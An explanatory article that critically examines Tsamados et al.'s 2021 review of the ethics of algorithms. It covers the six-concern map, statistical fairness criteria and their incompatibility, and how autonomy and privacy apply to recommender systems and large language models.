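# Fairness, autonomy, privacy and responsibility in "The ethics of algorithms: key problems and solutions" (Tsamados et al., 2021)

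## What is the paper, how was it made, and who has used it?

The ethics of algorithms is the study of the moral problems that arise when organisations hand all or part of a decision to software. Schools, hospitals, banks, courts and governments all do this now. *The ethics of algorithms* (Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) reviews what researchers wrote about these problems between late 2016 and early 2020, and the remedies they proposed. It updates a 2016 review of the field by a team that included some of the same people.

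Seven researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford's department for research on the internet and society, wrote the 2021 review. Andreas Tsamados is the first author, and the corresponding author is Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who has since moved to Yale. Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo also co-wrote the 2016 paper that the review's map comes from.

The journal *AI & Society* received the paper on 27 July 2020, and Tsamados and colleagues posted it on the preprint server SSRN that September. The journal accepted the paper in January 2021, published it online on 20 February as an "Open Forum" piece, and included it in the 2022 volume. In November 2021, Tsamados and colleagues republished it as chapter 8 of a Springer book, *Ethics, Governance, and Policies in Artificial Intelligence*.

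An algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps for getting from an input to an output. In machine learning, the software works out some of those steps from data, so people don't have to write them all in advance. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning model that is trained on large amounts of text, generates language and can be used for many tasks. Tsamados and colleagues use "algorithm" broadly, for the mathematical procedure, the program that carries it out and the program as configured for a particular job. In discussing bias, they mention language models only in passing, as systems that can reproduce the slant of texts that focus heavily on men.

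### The 2016 map

Brent Mittelstadt, Patrick Allo, Taddeo, Sandra Wachter and Floridi published the map as *The ethics of algorithms: Mapping the debate* in the journal *Big Data & Society*. They started from what the software does. An algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, and that evidence then prompts an action that may not be ethically neutral. Because software does much of this work with some independence from people, it is harder to say who is responsible for the result.

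Six concerns follow from that sequence. Three are epistemic, which means they are about the quality of the evidence. The evidence may be inconclusive (a correlation too weak to justify acting on), inscrutable (nobody can follow how the data led to the conclusion) or misguided (the data were skewed). Two more, unfair outcomes and transformative effects, are normative, which means they are about the ethical effects of the actions and decisions that an algorithm drives. The sixth, traceability, is both epistemic and normative.

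An invented example shows how the last three differ. A company buys software to score job applicants. The software has learned from the records of past employees that people who live near the office stay longer, so it marks down those who live far away. The neighbourhoods near the office are mostly white. The company therefore rejects Black applicants at a higher rate, although the correlation is real and nobody entered race into the system.

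This is an unfair outcome, a decision that unjustly disadvantages a group or person even when the evidence behind it is sound. The applicant's postcode works as a proxy, a seemingly neutral data point that reveals a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race or gender, on which law restricts unequal treatment). Mittelstadt (2021) writes in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship* that an action can count as discriminatory purely because of its effect on a protected group, however good the evidence was. Better data would therefore not necessarily help the rejected applicants. Whether the result is unfair also depends partly on which of several conflicting definitions of fairness one adopts.

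Transformative effects are changes in how people choose, how systems classify them and how much control they have over information about themselves, often without one obvious harm. The hiring software assigns each applicant a type built from other people's records, such as "likely to leave". Applicants never see the label. People hear which phrases score well and begin to write their CVs to suit the software. The software has changed how people look for work, though any one applicant would find it hard to point to a specific harm.

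Suppose a rejected job applicant complains. The vendor built the model, a data broker supplied some of the records, the employer chose the cut-off score and a recruiter followed it. Traceability means being able to find both the cause of such a harm and who is responsible for it. It is epistemic because someone has to reconstruct what happened, and normative because someone then has to answer for it. The employer may blame the algorithm instead, which philosophers call agency laundering.

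The categories overlap more in use than they appear to in the diagram. Tsamados and colleagues treat opacity as a result of inscrutable evidence, and so as an epistemic concern, but when they introduce the map they also list lack of transparency among the normative concerns. They put bias under misguided evidence and discrimination under unfair outcomes, though a single hiring system could easily show both. The map is probably best used as a checklist of questions to ask about a system, since one case can fall under more than one category.

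### How the authors found their literature

Tsamados et al. call their 2021 paper a "systematic search and review". They searched by a stated procedure, then discussed the results in prose. They used four databases, Scopus, Web of Science, PhilPapers and Google Scholar, to find work published between November 2016 and March 2020. In Scopus and Web of Science, they combined words for an algorithm ("algorithm", "machine learning", "software", "computer program") with seven sets of terms, including ethics, fairness, autonomy, discrimination and traceability. In PhilPapers and Google Scholar, they combined the words for an algorithm only with "ethics". Google Scholar returned about 93,000 results, and they looked at the first 100.

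| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Unique papers from the search | 4,891 |
| Papers chosen for full reading, from title and abstract | 180 |
| Papers rejected as off-topic | 62 |
| Papers kept | 118 |
| Further articles and books added | 37 |

Many of the 4,891 search results were purely technical papers, which helps explain why the number fell to 180. This was especially true of the results for "discrimination", a word that engineers also use for telling one class of object from another. The authors added 37 works, some from the bibliographies of the 118 papers and others because they agreed that these would help to clarify a point. Nearly a quarter of the 155 works therefore came from outside the search, and another team repeating the procedure would not arrive at the same set. The authors do not tally how many works fall under each concern, so readers cannot tell from the review which problems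 researchers studied most.

The search was also limited to English-language articles from peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings. When Tsamados and colleagues look beyond the West, to the Beijing AI Principles, they rely on an article whose first author, Huw Roberts, is also one of the review's seven authors. Drawing directly on Chinese or Spanish scholarship might have revealed different concerns, or changed the order of the same ones.

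More surprisingly, the search had no term for privacy. Informational privacy, a person's control over who has information about them and what is done with it, makes up half of the transformative-effects heading, and "privacy" is one of the article's keywords. A paper on privacy could be included only if it matched another term, such as "autonomy" or "ethics", or if the authors added it by hand. Gaps in their discussion of privacy may therefore come from the search more than from gaps in the field.

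March 2020 was two months before OpenAI researchers described GPT-3, the model that first made LLMs widely known, and more than two and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The review's evidence comes from a period when the algorithms that caused concern typically scored, ranked or recommended things.

Tsamados et al. conclude that the six categories "have withstood the test of time". Taddeo and Floridi also co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced those categories, so they were partly judging their own work, but the bigger problem is how the literature was searched. Most of the search terms (traceability, autonomy, opacity, discrimination, responsibility) name things that were already on the 2016 map, and the authors then arranged what they found under its six headings. Such a search is likely to miss literature that doesn't fit the map, although "ethics" on its own could bring in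 anything. The authors acknowledge that the 2016 paper's references had gone out of date, and they name one subject the map had not explicitly captured, the use of algorithms for socially good ends. Still, their conclusion is better evidence that the map remained convenient than that it was complete.

### Citations and use in governance

In May 2026, Crossref, the registry in which publishers record identifiers for their articles, counted 261 citations of the 2021 review, while OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, counted 318. Such gaps are common because Crossref counts a citation when a publisher deposits a reference list that it can match to the article's identifier, while OpenAlex also includes preprints and repository copies. The journal article, the SSRN preprint and the book chapter also have separate identifiers, so a reference to one may not count towards another.

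OpenAlex lists 22 citations in 2021, 69 in 2022, 66 in 2023, 47 in 2024, 90 in 2025, and 23 in 2026 up to the date of the count. The article is about pre-ChatGPT algorithms, yet it was cited most in 2025. People working on LLMs may have been going back to the older literature, or far more people may have been writing about AI ethics. A change in what the index covers could also have caused the jump. We can't tell which from the totals alone.

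Citation counts also give a passing footnote the same weight as a borrowed framework, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone uses the review to govern AI. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a structured literature review concerned with governance, cites the paper as reference 56. This shows that the paper circulates among people who write about responsible AI, but not that it changed any rules.

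The clearest case of official use involves the 2016 map, not the 2021 review. In December 2021 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, published Mittelstadt's report on AI and the doctor-patient relationship, written in response to a call from its Committee on Bioethics. The report's section on common ethical challenges includes an adapted version of the map, and a footnote acknowledges that the section draws heavily on the 2016 study. The section does not cite the 2021 review, although that had been online for ten months. The Council of Europe's web version of the section, *Common ethical challenges in AI*, also credits only Mittelstadt and his 2016 co-authors.

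Mittelstadt's own updated version of the diagram has entries for group privacy, distributed responsibility, automation bias (the tendency to trust a system's output because it seems objective), safety and resilience, and ethical auditing. The Council of Europe report uses the map's vocabulary only to introduce the problem. To discuss what AI may do to medical care, Mittelstadt uses six different themes, and two of them, unequal access to good care and the dilution of the patient's own account of their well-being, have no heading on the map. His recommendations are also specific to medicine: requirements for intelligible explanations so that patients can give informed consent, a public register of medical AI systems, and the collection of sensitive data to check for bias.

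Researchers had used the map in a similar way before the 2021 review. *From What to How* (Morley et al., 2019) surveyed publicly available tools for turning AI ethics principles into practice, and based its opening table of ethical concerns on the map. Jessica Morley later co-wrote the 2021 review, and Mittelstadt was the map's first author, so both uses came from the map's creators or their collaborators. Official use of the 2021 review may still be wider, though its citation count is not evidence of this. Governments often borrow ideas without citing them, and scholarly indexes cover government documents patchily.

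### Whether six concerns are enough for language models

Since ChatGPT's release, other researchers have produced new maps of the ethical issues. Thilo Hagendorff's scoping review, *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), sorted 378 issues into 19 topic areas. A systematic review of 116 papers on the ethics of LLMs sorted 434 issues into 39 categories. The 2016 map could still hold despite these larger numbers, because its broad categories can contain many narrower ones. Several of Hagendorff's areas, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, fit within it. Hallucinations, cybercrime and copyright are harder to place.

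*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme for auditing LLMs. Floridi, one of its four authors, had helped to create the 2016 map, but the paper instead organised social and ethical risks by six risk areas from a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. The table compares those six areas, plus copyright, with the 2016 map.

| Issue with LLMs | Nearest concern on the 2016 map | Fit |
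|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Unfair outcomes | Good |
| Leaks of sensitive information | Transformative effects (privacy) | Good for personal data |
| Harm through interaction with users | Transformative effects (autonomy) | Partial |
| False or fabricated content | Misguided evidence | Poor |
| Malicious use | Traceability | Poor |
| Automation and environmental harms | None | Poor |
| Copyright | None | Poor |

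Of the problems that fit the 2016 map poorly, fabricated content is the most instructive. The map treats an algorithm's output as evidence that someone then acts on. When a chatbot invents a court case, the text itself is the product, and it can mislead a reader whether or not any decision follows. The invention fits only loosely under misguided evidence, where the trouble begins with bad data, because a language model can write a false sentence after training on true ones. Mökander and colleagues point out that statistical methods struggle to separate what is correct from what is merely plausible. They suggest measuring the problem with tests such as TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but warn that even a strong score would not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field.

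Malicious use does not fit the map for another reason. The map was made for harms that organisations cause with their own systems, mostly through carelessness or indifference. If a fraudster uses an LLM to write convincing letters, the model may be working exactly as its developer intended. Traceability would help to catch the fraudster, but it does not describe what the fraudster did wrong. The remedies also differ. To reduce this risk, Mökander and colleagues look to licensing agreements and controlled access, which restrict who can use a model and for what. On data, the map covers quality and the privacy of the people described, so it may not cover the copyright complaint of a novelist whose books went into a training set without permission.

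Even discrimination, where the fit is good, is harder to assess with an LLM. The hiring software performed one task, so an auditor could compare its scores across groups of applicants. An LLM may screen CVs for one customer and draft poems for another, and what counts as unjust discrimination varies with the setting and the jurisdiction. Mökander and colleagues conclude that an audit of the model alone can expose some root causes, such as skewed training data, but reveals little about unjust discrimination as such. To assess that, they propose auditing particular products built on the model, before release and again during use. They would require every LLM provider to undergo model audits, but would use product audits more selectively.

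## When is an algorithm's outcome unfair, and what can be done?

Bias and discrimination are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Tsamados and colleagues use "bias" neutrally, for a "deviation from a standard", a phrase they take from Danks and London (2017). Discrimination is an unjust effect on a person or group. Bathroom scales that add a kilo to everyone are biased but don't discriminate against anyone. Developers sometimes add a statistical bias on purpose to offset a skew in their training data. The invented hiring software, by contrast, made sound predictions but still discriminated.

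An employer discriminates directly by rejecting a woman because she is a woman, and indirectly by applying a neutral-looking rule that puts women at a disadvantage without good reason. US lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) illustrates disparate impact with the Duke Power Company, which began to require a high school diploma for promotion in 1955. The rule drastically cut the number of Black employees who could qualify. In 1971 the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. The same disparity would have been lawful if the job had really needed a diploma. People can therefore use statistics to find a disparity, but they still have to judge whether there is a good reason for it.

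### The four criteria

Researchers have tried to define fairness in ways they can calculate. Tsamados and colleagues credit Wong (2019) with identifying up to 21 definitions in the literature. That number depends heavily on how one counts. Corbett-Davies and Goel sort the most prominent definitions into three classes, one of which, classification parity, covers at least eight measures.

The 2021 review lists four main definitions of fairness. The examples in the table involve a hypothetical court that uses risk scores to decide which defendants to detain before trial.

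| Criterion | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-classification | Decisions make no explicit use of protected characteristics or their proxies | Two defendants who differ only in race get the same decision |
| Classification parity | Measures of predictive performance, such as error rates, are equal across groups | Among defendants who would not reoffend, the court detains the same share of each group |
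| Calibration | People with the same score have the same rate of the outcome, whatever their group | Among defendants who score 7, the same share of each group reoffends |
| Statistical parity | The average probability estimate is equal across groups | Black and white defendants have the same average risk score |

The review cites two papers for its four definitions of fairness, but neither proposes all four. Corbett-Davies and Goel list only the first three and treat equal rates of positive decisions (demographic parity) as one kind of classification parity. The review's wording for statistical parity closely follows a passage in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016). They mention the idea mainly to set it aside, writing that it is often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment.

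The review also defines two of the other terms more loosely than its source does. It defines calibration as how well-calibrated an algorithm is between groups, which is nearly circular. Its definition of anti-classification rules out proxies for protected characteristics, as Corbett-Davies and Goel's summary does, but their formal definition requires only that people who match on everything except protected characteristics get the same decision. A lender that ignores race but relies on postcodes could meet the formal definition and fail the review's.

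In a revision of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) replaced the three classes with two families: definitions that limit the disparities a decision produces, and definitions that limit the influence of protected characteristics on the decision. They no longer count calibration as a separate constraint. They argue that, in practice, accurate scores that are allowed to depend on group membership are calibrated, while scores that ignore it typically are not.

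### Why the criteria conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica correctly reported that in Broward County, Florida, it had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it labelled a larger share of Black defendants as high-risk. The developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races.

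Kleinberg and colleagues proved that disputes like this usually have no technical solution. They considered three conditions on a risk score:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the same share of each group reoffends (equal base rates) or if prediction is perfect.

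To see why, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who will not reoffend and y the average score of those who will. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranging gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p/(1 − p) must be the same too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

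A similar conflict arises when a tool gives a yes-or-no label instead of a score, a result Corbett-Davies and Goel credit to Chouldechova (2017). Suppose a tool labels some people in two groups of 1,000 as high-risk. In both groups, 70% of the people with the label reoffend, and the tool labels 70% of reoffenders high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
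| Reoffenders with the label | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone with the label | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders with the label | 150 | 60 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive it in group A. Labelling another 180 people in group B who will not reoffend would equalise the false positive rates, but only 37% of the labels in group B would then be correct, and nobody in group A would be better off.

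Tsamados and colleagues cite the theorem for their statement that the four definitions are generally incompatible, but the proof covers only calibration and a form of classification parity. It does not involve statistical parity. It also does not establish a conflict with anti-classification, since the scoring rules that Kleinberg and colleagues consider never use a person's group as an input.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. Corbett-Davies and Goel see the theorem as less of a limit on fairness, because they think most of the conflicting measures are poor ones. If two groups differ in their underlying risk, their error rates will generally differ even when the algorithm estimates every individual's risk correctly. They usually prefer a single threshold, so that people with the same risk get the same treatment. The threshold is set by weighing benefits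 against harms. For example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the court detains anyone with at least a 50% risk.

This is a sensible starting point, but it depends on what the risk score measures. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that US police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model trained on arrests can overestimate the risk that Black defendants pose. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where researchers believe the distortion is smaller. Detention could also harm one group more than another, which might justify different thresholds.

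### Why deleting race or gender is not enough

Removing protected characteristics from the data often fails to prevent unfair outcomes because proxies such as postcodes remain. Removing the proxies too is hard, since nearly every variable commonly used in predictive models correlates at least partly with some protected characteristic. Some of these variables, such as education in hiring, may also be legitimate grounds for a decision.

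A lender can deliberately discriminate while keeping its scores calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, and the bank has not used race. But it can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole districts.

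Deleting protected characteristics from the data can also make decisions less fair. In many US jurisdictions, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores gender overstates their risk. In the Broward County data, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A court that relied on these scores would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and in 2016 its Supreme Court approved the practice on the ground that it made the scores more accurate. "The ethics of algorithms: key problems and solutions" uses the same example to argue that fair decisions sometimes require protected characteristics.

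Commercial software used in US health care produced a large racial disparity even though it left out race. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied this software, which health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had its inputs and scores, which outside researchers rarely get, and records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 compared with 3.8).

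The problem arose because the developers had chosen to predict the cost of a patient's care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the obstacles that poorer patients face in getting care, discrimination by doctors and lower trust in the health system. The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The software was therefore nearly unbiased when judged by cost, but badly biased when judged by illness.

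To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is often quoted, but a practical repair achieved less. When the researchers trained new models without using race, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total costs and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. Doctors, who also had a say in enrolment, corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation based on the scores alone.

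### The remedies

Obermeyer and colleagues could find this disparity only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. A company that never collects such data can't check its results in the same way. Tsamados and colleagues draw on Veale and Binns (2017) and Katell and colleagues (2020) for two possible remedies. In one, an outside body holds the sensitive data, looks for discrimination in the company's data and models, and tries to reduce it. The company would not need to store records of people's race or religion, but having the outside body store them creates a privacy risk too. The outside body could also do little without the company's cooperation.

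The other remedy is a shared, community-run store of practical experience with data and models. One useful entry would be a warning that medical costs are a poor proxy for illness. The store needs no sensitive data and is probably cheap, but developers don't have to consult it. An organisation could use both remedies.

Neither remedy settles which definition of fairness to apply, and Tsamados and colleagues are surprised that so few researchers have asked the public. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked US participants in two online experiments. Each participant read about a loan officer with $50,000 to divide between two applicants, who had each asked for the full amount. The applicants' loan repayment rates were 55% and 50%, 70% and 40%, 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%, depending on the version. Participants rated the fairness of three decisions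 from 1 to 9: giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting it equally, or dividing it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200.

In the first experiment, 200 participants rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal split in every version. They rated it as fairer than giving everything to the better repayer only in the two versions with the smaller gaps. The second experiment, with 1,800 participants, added information about the applicants' race. Participants again rated the proportional split as fairest overall. When the gap in repayment rates was large, they rated giving everything to the better repayer as fairer than an equal split, but only if the better repayer was Black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action.

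The review reports that people in this study preferred "calibrated fairness", which is easy to confuse with calibration, one of the four criteria the review lists shortly before. In the loan study, calibrated fairness means dividing money in proportion to merit, and Saxena and colleagues point out in a footnote that other researchers define calibration differently. Their experiments tested none of the review's four criteria. The review also says that Saxena and colleagues argue for affirmative action, but they were reporting what their participants seemed to support. A loan fund is also unusually easy to divide. A court must either detain a defendant or not, so the participants' most popular answer isn't available there, or in many of the other cases that matter most.

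According to the review, Wong (2019) holds that a decision's legitimacy depends on the reasons behind it. Providers should justify their design choices with reasons that the people worst affected could accept, and revise them when new reasons emerge. One way to find out what those people would accept is participatory design, which includes them in the design process. In the invented risk tool example, the court would owe an explanation to the 150 people in group A whom it wrongly labelled high-risk. This is more demanding than choosing a formula and publishing the result. It is less clear what the court should do if those 150 people reject every reason it offers, or if any change that satisfies them harms someone else.

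Tsamados and colleagues warn that measures of fairness are often inadequate when organisations apply a system to people who are already disadvantaged, because nobody can "optimise around" existing economic, social and political power. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) raise a similar objection in *POTs*. Software could distribute police officers evenly between neighbourhoods and still harm minorities, if contact with the police is more dangerous for them. A facial recognition system could work equally well on every skin colour and still deprive the whole population of privacy. Most fairness methods also assume that the provider wants to fix the problem, so Kulynych and colleagues propose tools that affected people can use without the provider's help, for example to counter the effects of a credit-scoring system.

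The objection is right about the limits of a fairness score, but measurement is still useful. The hospital study did not remove the barriers that keep Black patients from getting care, but it showed that the software led to sick people getting less help because of those barriers, and that predicting illness instead of cost would nearly double the Black share of the highest-risk group. It is important to choose a standard that reflects what people need, because an auditor who had checked only whether the scores predicted costs equally well for both races would have found almost nothing wrong.

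### Do the criteria work for language models?

All of these criteria were developed for software with a fixed task and, usually, a table of facts about each person. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024; since revised) argues that such criteria do not carry over to general-purpose LLMs.

Anti-classification fails for LLMs because developers can't delete gender from training text the way a lender can delete a gender column from a table. Names and pronouns reveal gender, as do many nouns in Spanish and German. Anthis and colleagues also cite research showing that LLMs can easily guess personal characteristics from people's Reddit profiles. Removing all of these clues would distort the text or make it nonsensical.

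The group criteria are also hard to apply to a general-purpose LLM, because they require a defined population, such as the defendants in one county, and the LLM has no obvious one. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no nontrivial model can perform fairly across all the populations it might be used on. Different tasks also require different information. A lender may need to ignore gender, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex and whether she is pregnant, so removing that information from the model to make lending fairer could make it worse for medical use.

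Anthis and colleagues use "impossibility" in a weaker sense than Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved a theorem. They say that they did not develop their argument mathematically, and that new definitions designed for general-purpose systems might avoid the problem. They also leave open how far an LLM could partly satisfy the existing criteria. Their argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who certifies an LLM as fair in general, but it is much less of an obstacle to testing one in a particular job.

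Suppose an employer has an LLM accept or reject each applicant for one post. There is now a population and a yes-or-no decision, so the group criteria apply again:

- **Demographic parity**, the yes-or-no form of statistical parity, is easy to check, because the employer can compare acceptance rates straight away.
- **Equal precision**, which Anthis and colleagues treat as the yes-or-no form of calibration, means that the same share of accepted applicants in each group turns out to do the job well. The employer can check this after some months.
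- **Equal error rates** are harder to check, because the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

The conflict between fairness criteria also arises with LLMs. Chouldechova's result concerns the decisions themselves, so it applies whether an LLM, an older scoring tool or a recruiter makes them.

Anti-classification is still useful only as an external test for direct discrimination. An auditor can change the name on a CV, leave everything else alone and see whether the decision changes. A model that passes may still give applicants lower scores because of their dialect or postcode, so the auditor also needs to compare results across real groups of applicants. Anthis and colleagues criticise researchers who change only the wording of a prompt, for instance from standard American English to African American English, because someone who had grown up in a different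 group would differ in more than writing style.

They have a similar complaint about many existing tests of LLMs. Researchers have asked models for yes-or-no advice while varying the user's stated gender, and have compared the films that models recommend to users of different races or religions. These tests can uncover disparities, but a model that showed none would at best achieve demographic parity, which few people regard as enough for fairness.

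Anthis and colleagues instead propose that developers share data on how people use their models, and that evaluators study particular uses together with the people affected. There are too many uses to study by hand, so they also suggest that AI systems could help write and run the tests, though a model may miss the same problems as the model it checks. Models also need to be tested in combination. If one model summarises CVs and another ranks the summaries, the result can be unfair even when each model passes its own test. This strengthens the case for the product audits that Mökander and colleagues proposed, since an employer's hiring system may contain several models.

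## How do algorithms affect autonomy and privacy?

Some changes that algorithms cause don't hurt anyone in particular. Suppose a music service sorts songs by mood instead of genre. Record companies start commissioning songs for the "focus" playlist, and after a few years listeners talk about music in terms of mood too. No listener has grounds for complaint, but the service has changed how a society describes its music. The 2016 map's category of "transformative effects" included such shifts, and the Council of Europe still uses the term that broadly, for "subtle shifts in how the world is conceptualised and organised".

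Tsamados and colleagues say much less about the wider idea. They use the heading for autonomy and informational privacy, which they treat together because they think losing one leads to losing the other. This narrower subject is easier to act on, since one can at least ask whether a person was able to choose or refuse, but it has no obvious place for the change in how people think about music.

### Three sources of lost autonomy

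Tsamados and colleagues attribute the loss of autonomy to three causes: algorithms are everywhere and steer people's choices, users have a limited understanding of them, and users have no power to appeal. Recommender systems, which predict what a user will like and suggest it, involve all three.

A video service steers its users when it lines up the next video before they have decided whether to watch another. *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi) describes a range of such influence, from helpfully filtering out irrelevant options, through nudging, to manipulation. It draws on the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who compares recommenders to traps. A trap works only if its maker understands what the animal wants, so it exploits the animal's choices rather than overriding them. This makes the loss of autonomy hard to notice, because someone who has watched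 videos until 2 a.m. did want to see each one.

The same viewer may not understand why the service keeps suggesting videos about dieting. The reason could be her own viewing history or the habits of strangers with similar histories. An explanation would help, but Milano and colleagues point out that accurate explanations can be hard to compute and can have side effects. For example, if the service tells people it recommends a video because the video is popular, it may become even more popular.

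Suppose a viewer presses "not interested" but the diet videos keep coming, and she has nobody to appeal to. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, whom the review cites, call what she lacks second-order power. Lacking it can harm other people more than viewers. For example, a video maker may lose most of her audience and income after an update that nobody will explain.

The review does not rank the three sources, but steering alone seems a weak ground for complaint. A good bookseller also steers customers, but they can ask why she chose a book and can ignore her advice. Steering becomes a serious threat to autonomy when people can't see the reasons for it or do anything about it. This fits a point that Tsamados and colleagues take from Floridi and Cowls (2019), that algorithms should promote people's autonomy and people must also be able to limit and reverse what the algorithms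 do.

### Why one person can't opt out

The review's argument about privacy, a subject its literature search had no term for, runs as follows:

1. A recommender builds each person's profile partly from the behaviour of similar people.
2. If enough people share their data, the system can make fairly good predictions about someone who has shared little.
3. A person who refuses to share data therefore does not escape prediction.
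4. So nobody's informational privacy is secure without group privacy, meaning protection for the groups that profiling assembles, whether or not anyone identifies a member.

Suppose Dana tells a video service nothing about herself, but it has a record of her watching two particular films. Of 1,000 other people who watched both, 800 have young children. The service can estimate an 80% chance that Dana does too, and she can't change that estimate by withholding her own details.

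The first two steps are sound, but the third is true only if the service already has some data about Dana, in this case the two films. Without any data about her, it could only assume that she was like its average user, so refusing to share data does reduce what a company can infer. Milano and colleagues warn that refusing can also backfire, because a system could treat strict privacy settings as a sign that someone has "something to hide".

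The fourth step is stronger than the others support. Milano and colleagues, whom the review cites for the argument, conclude only that it may not be feasible to shield individuals completely from such inferences. Tsamados and colleagues first say that this "may be impossible", but their next sentence says that individual privacy "cannot be secured" without group privacy. One difficulty is that guesses can be wrong. If Dana has no children, the service has learned nothing true about her, though it may still treat her badly because of its mistake. Another is that a law could forbid companies to act on certain guesses and still give groups no rights of their own. That law could be called a form of group privacy, since it protects everyone a company might put in the category, but then the conclusion depends mostly on how "group privacy" is defined.

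The argument does establish that asking people for consent one at a time can't control what companies infer about them. LLMs have made this problem worse because they can draw such inferences from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models the comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and asked for traits such as location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a writer who never names their city complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. The model infers that the city is Melbourne, which is associated with that manoeuvre. It learned this connection from what other people wrote about Melbourne's traffic.

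LLMs can also work out who wrote something. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tried to match pseudonymous accounts to the people behind them. Their best method found up to 68% of the true matches with 90% of its answers correct, while the best method without an LLM found almost none. People could once rely on nobody spending hours reading their old posts, but that protection has largely gone.

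### Does lost privacy mean lost autonomy?

Tsamados and colleagues argue that recommender systems help to form people's identities by intervening in their choices, so people who lose control over their information also lose autonomy. Milano and colleagues give two reasons for the claim about identity. First, a recommender keeps revising its model of a person as other users react to its suggestions, so it does more than track an existing identity. Second, its categories may not match any that people recognise, so users who could read their own profiles might learn nothing from them. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, likewise argues that recommenders construct people's experiences rather than merely reflecting their preferences.

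Even if this is right, the link between privacy and autonomy is weaker than the review suggests. If a thief steals a database and never opens it, people lose control over their information, but their choices are unaffected. A video service that plays the same endless sequence to everybody can weaken their self-control without any information about them. Lost privacy reduces autonomy only when someone uses the information to influence a person and the information makes that influence more effective.

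Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested that last condition with an LLM in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts and one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 was the more persuasive side 64.4% of the time. Without them, its persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human opponent's. The 64.4% supports the review less strongly than it may seem to, because it compares GPT-4 with people who had no personal information and so does not measure how much the information added.

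Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues, with almost 77,000 participants in the UK. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's attitudes. Training a model further for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models gave people many factual claims to consider and tended to be less accurate.

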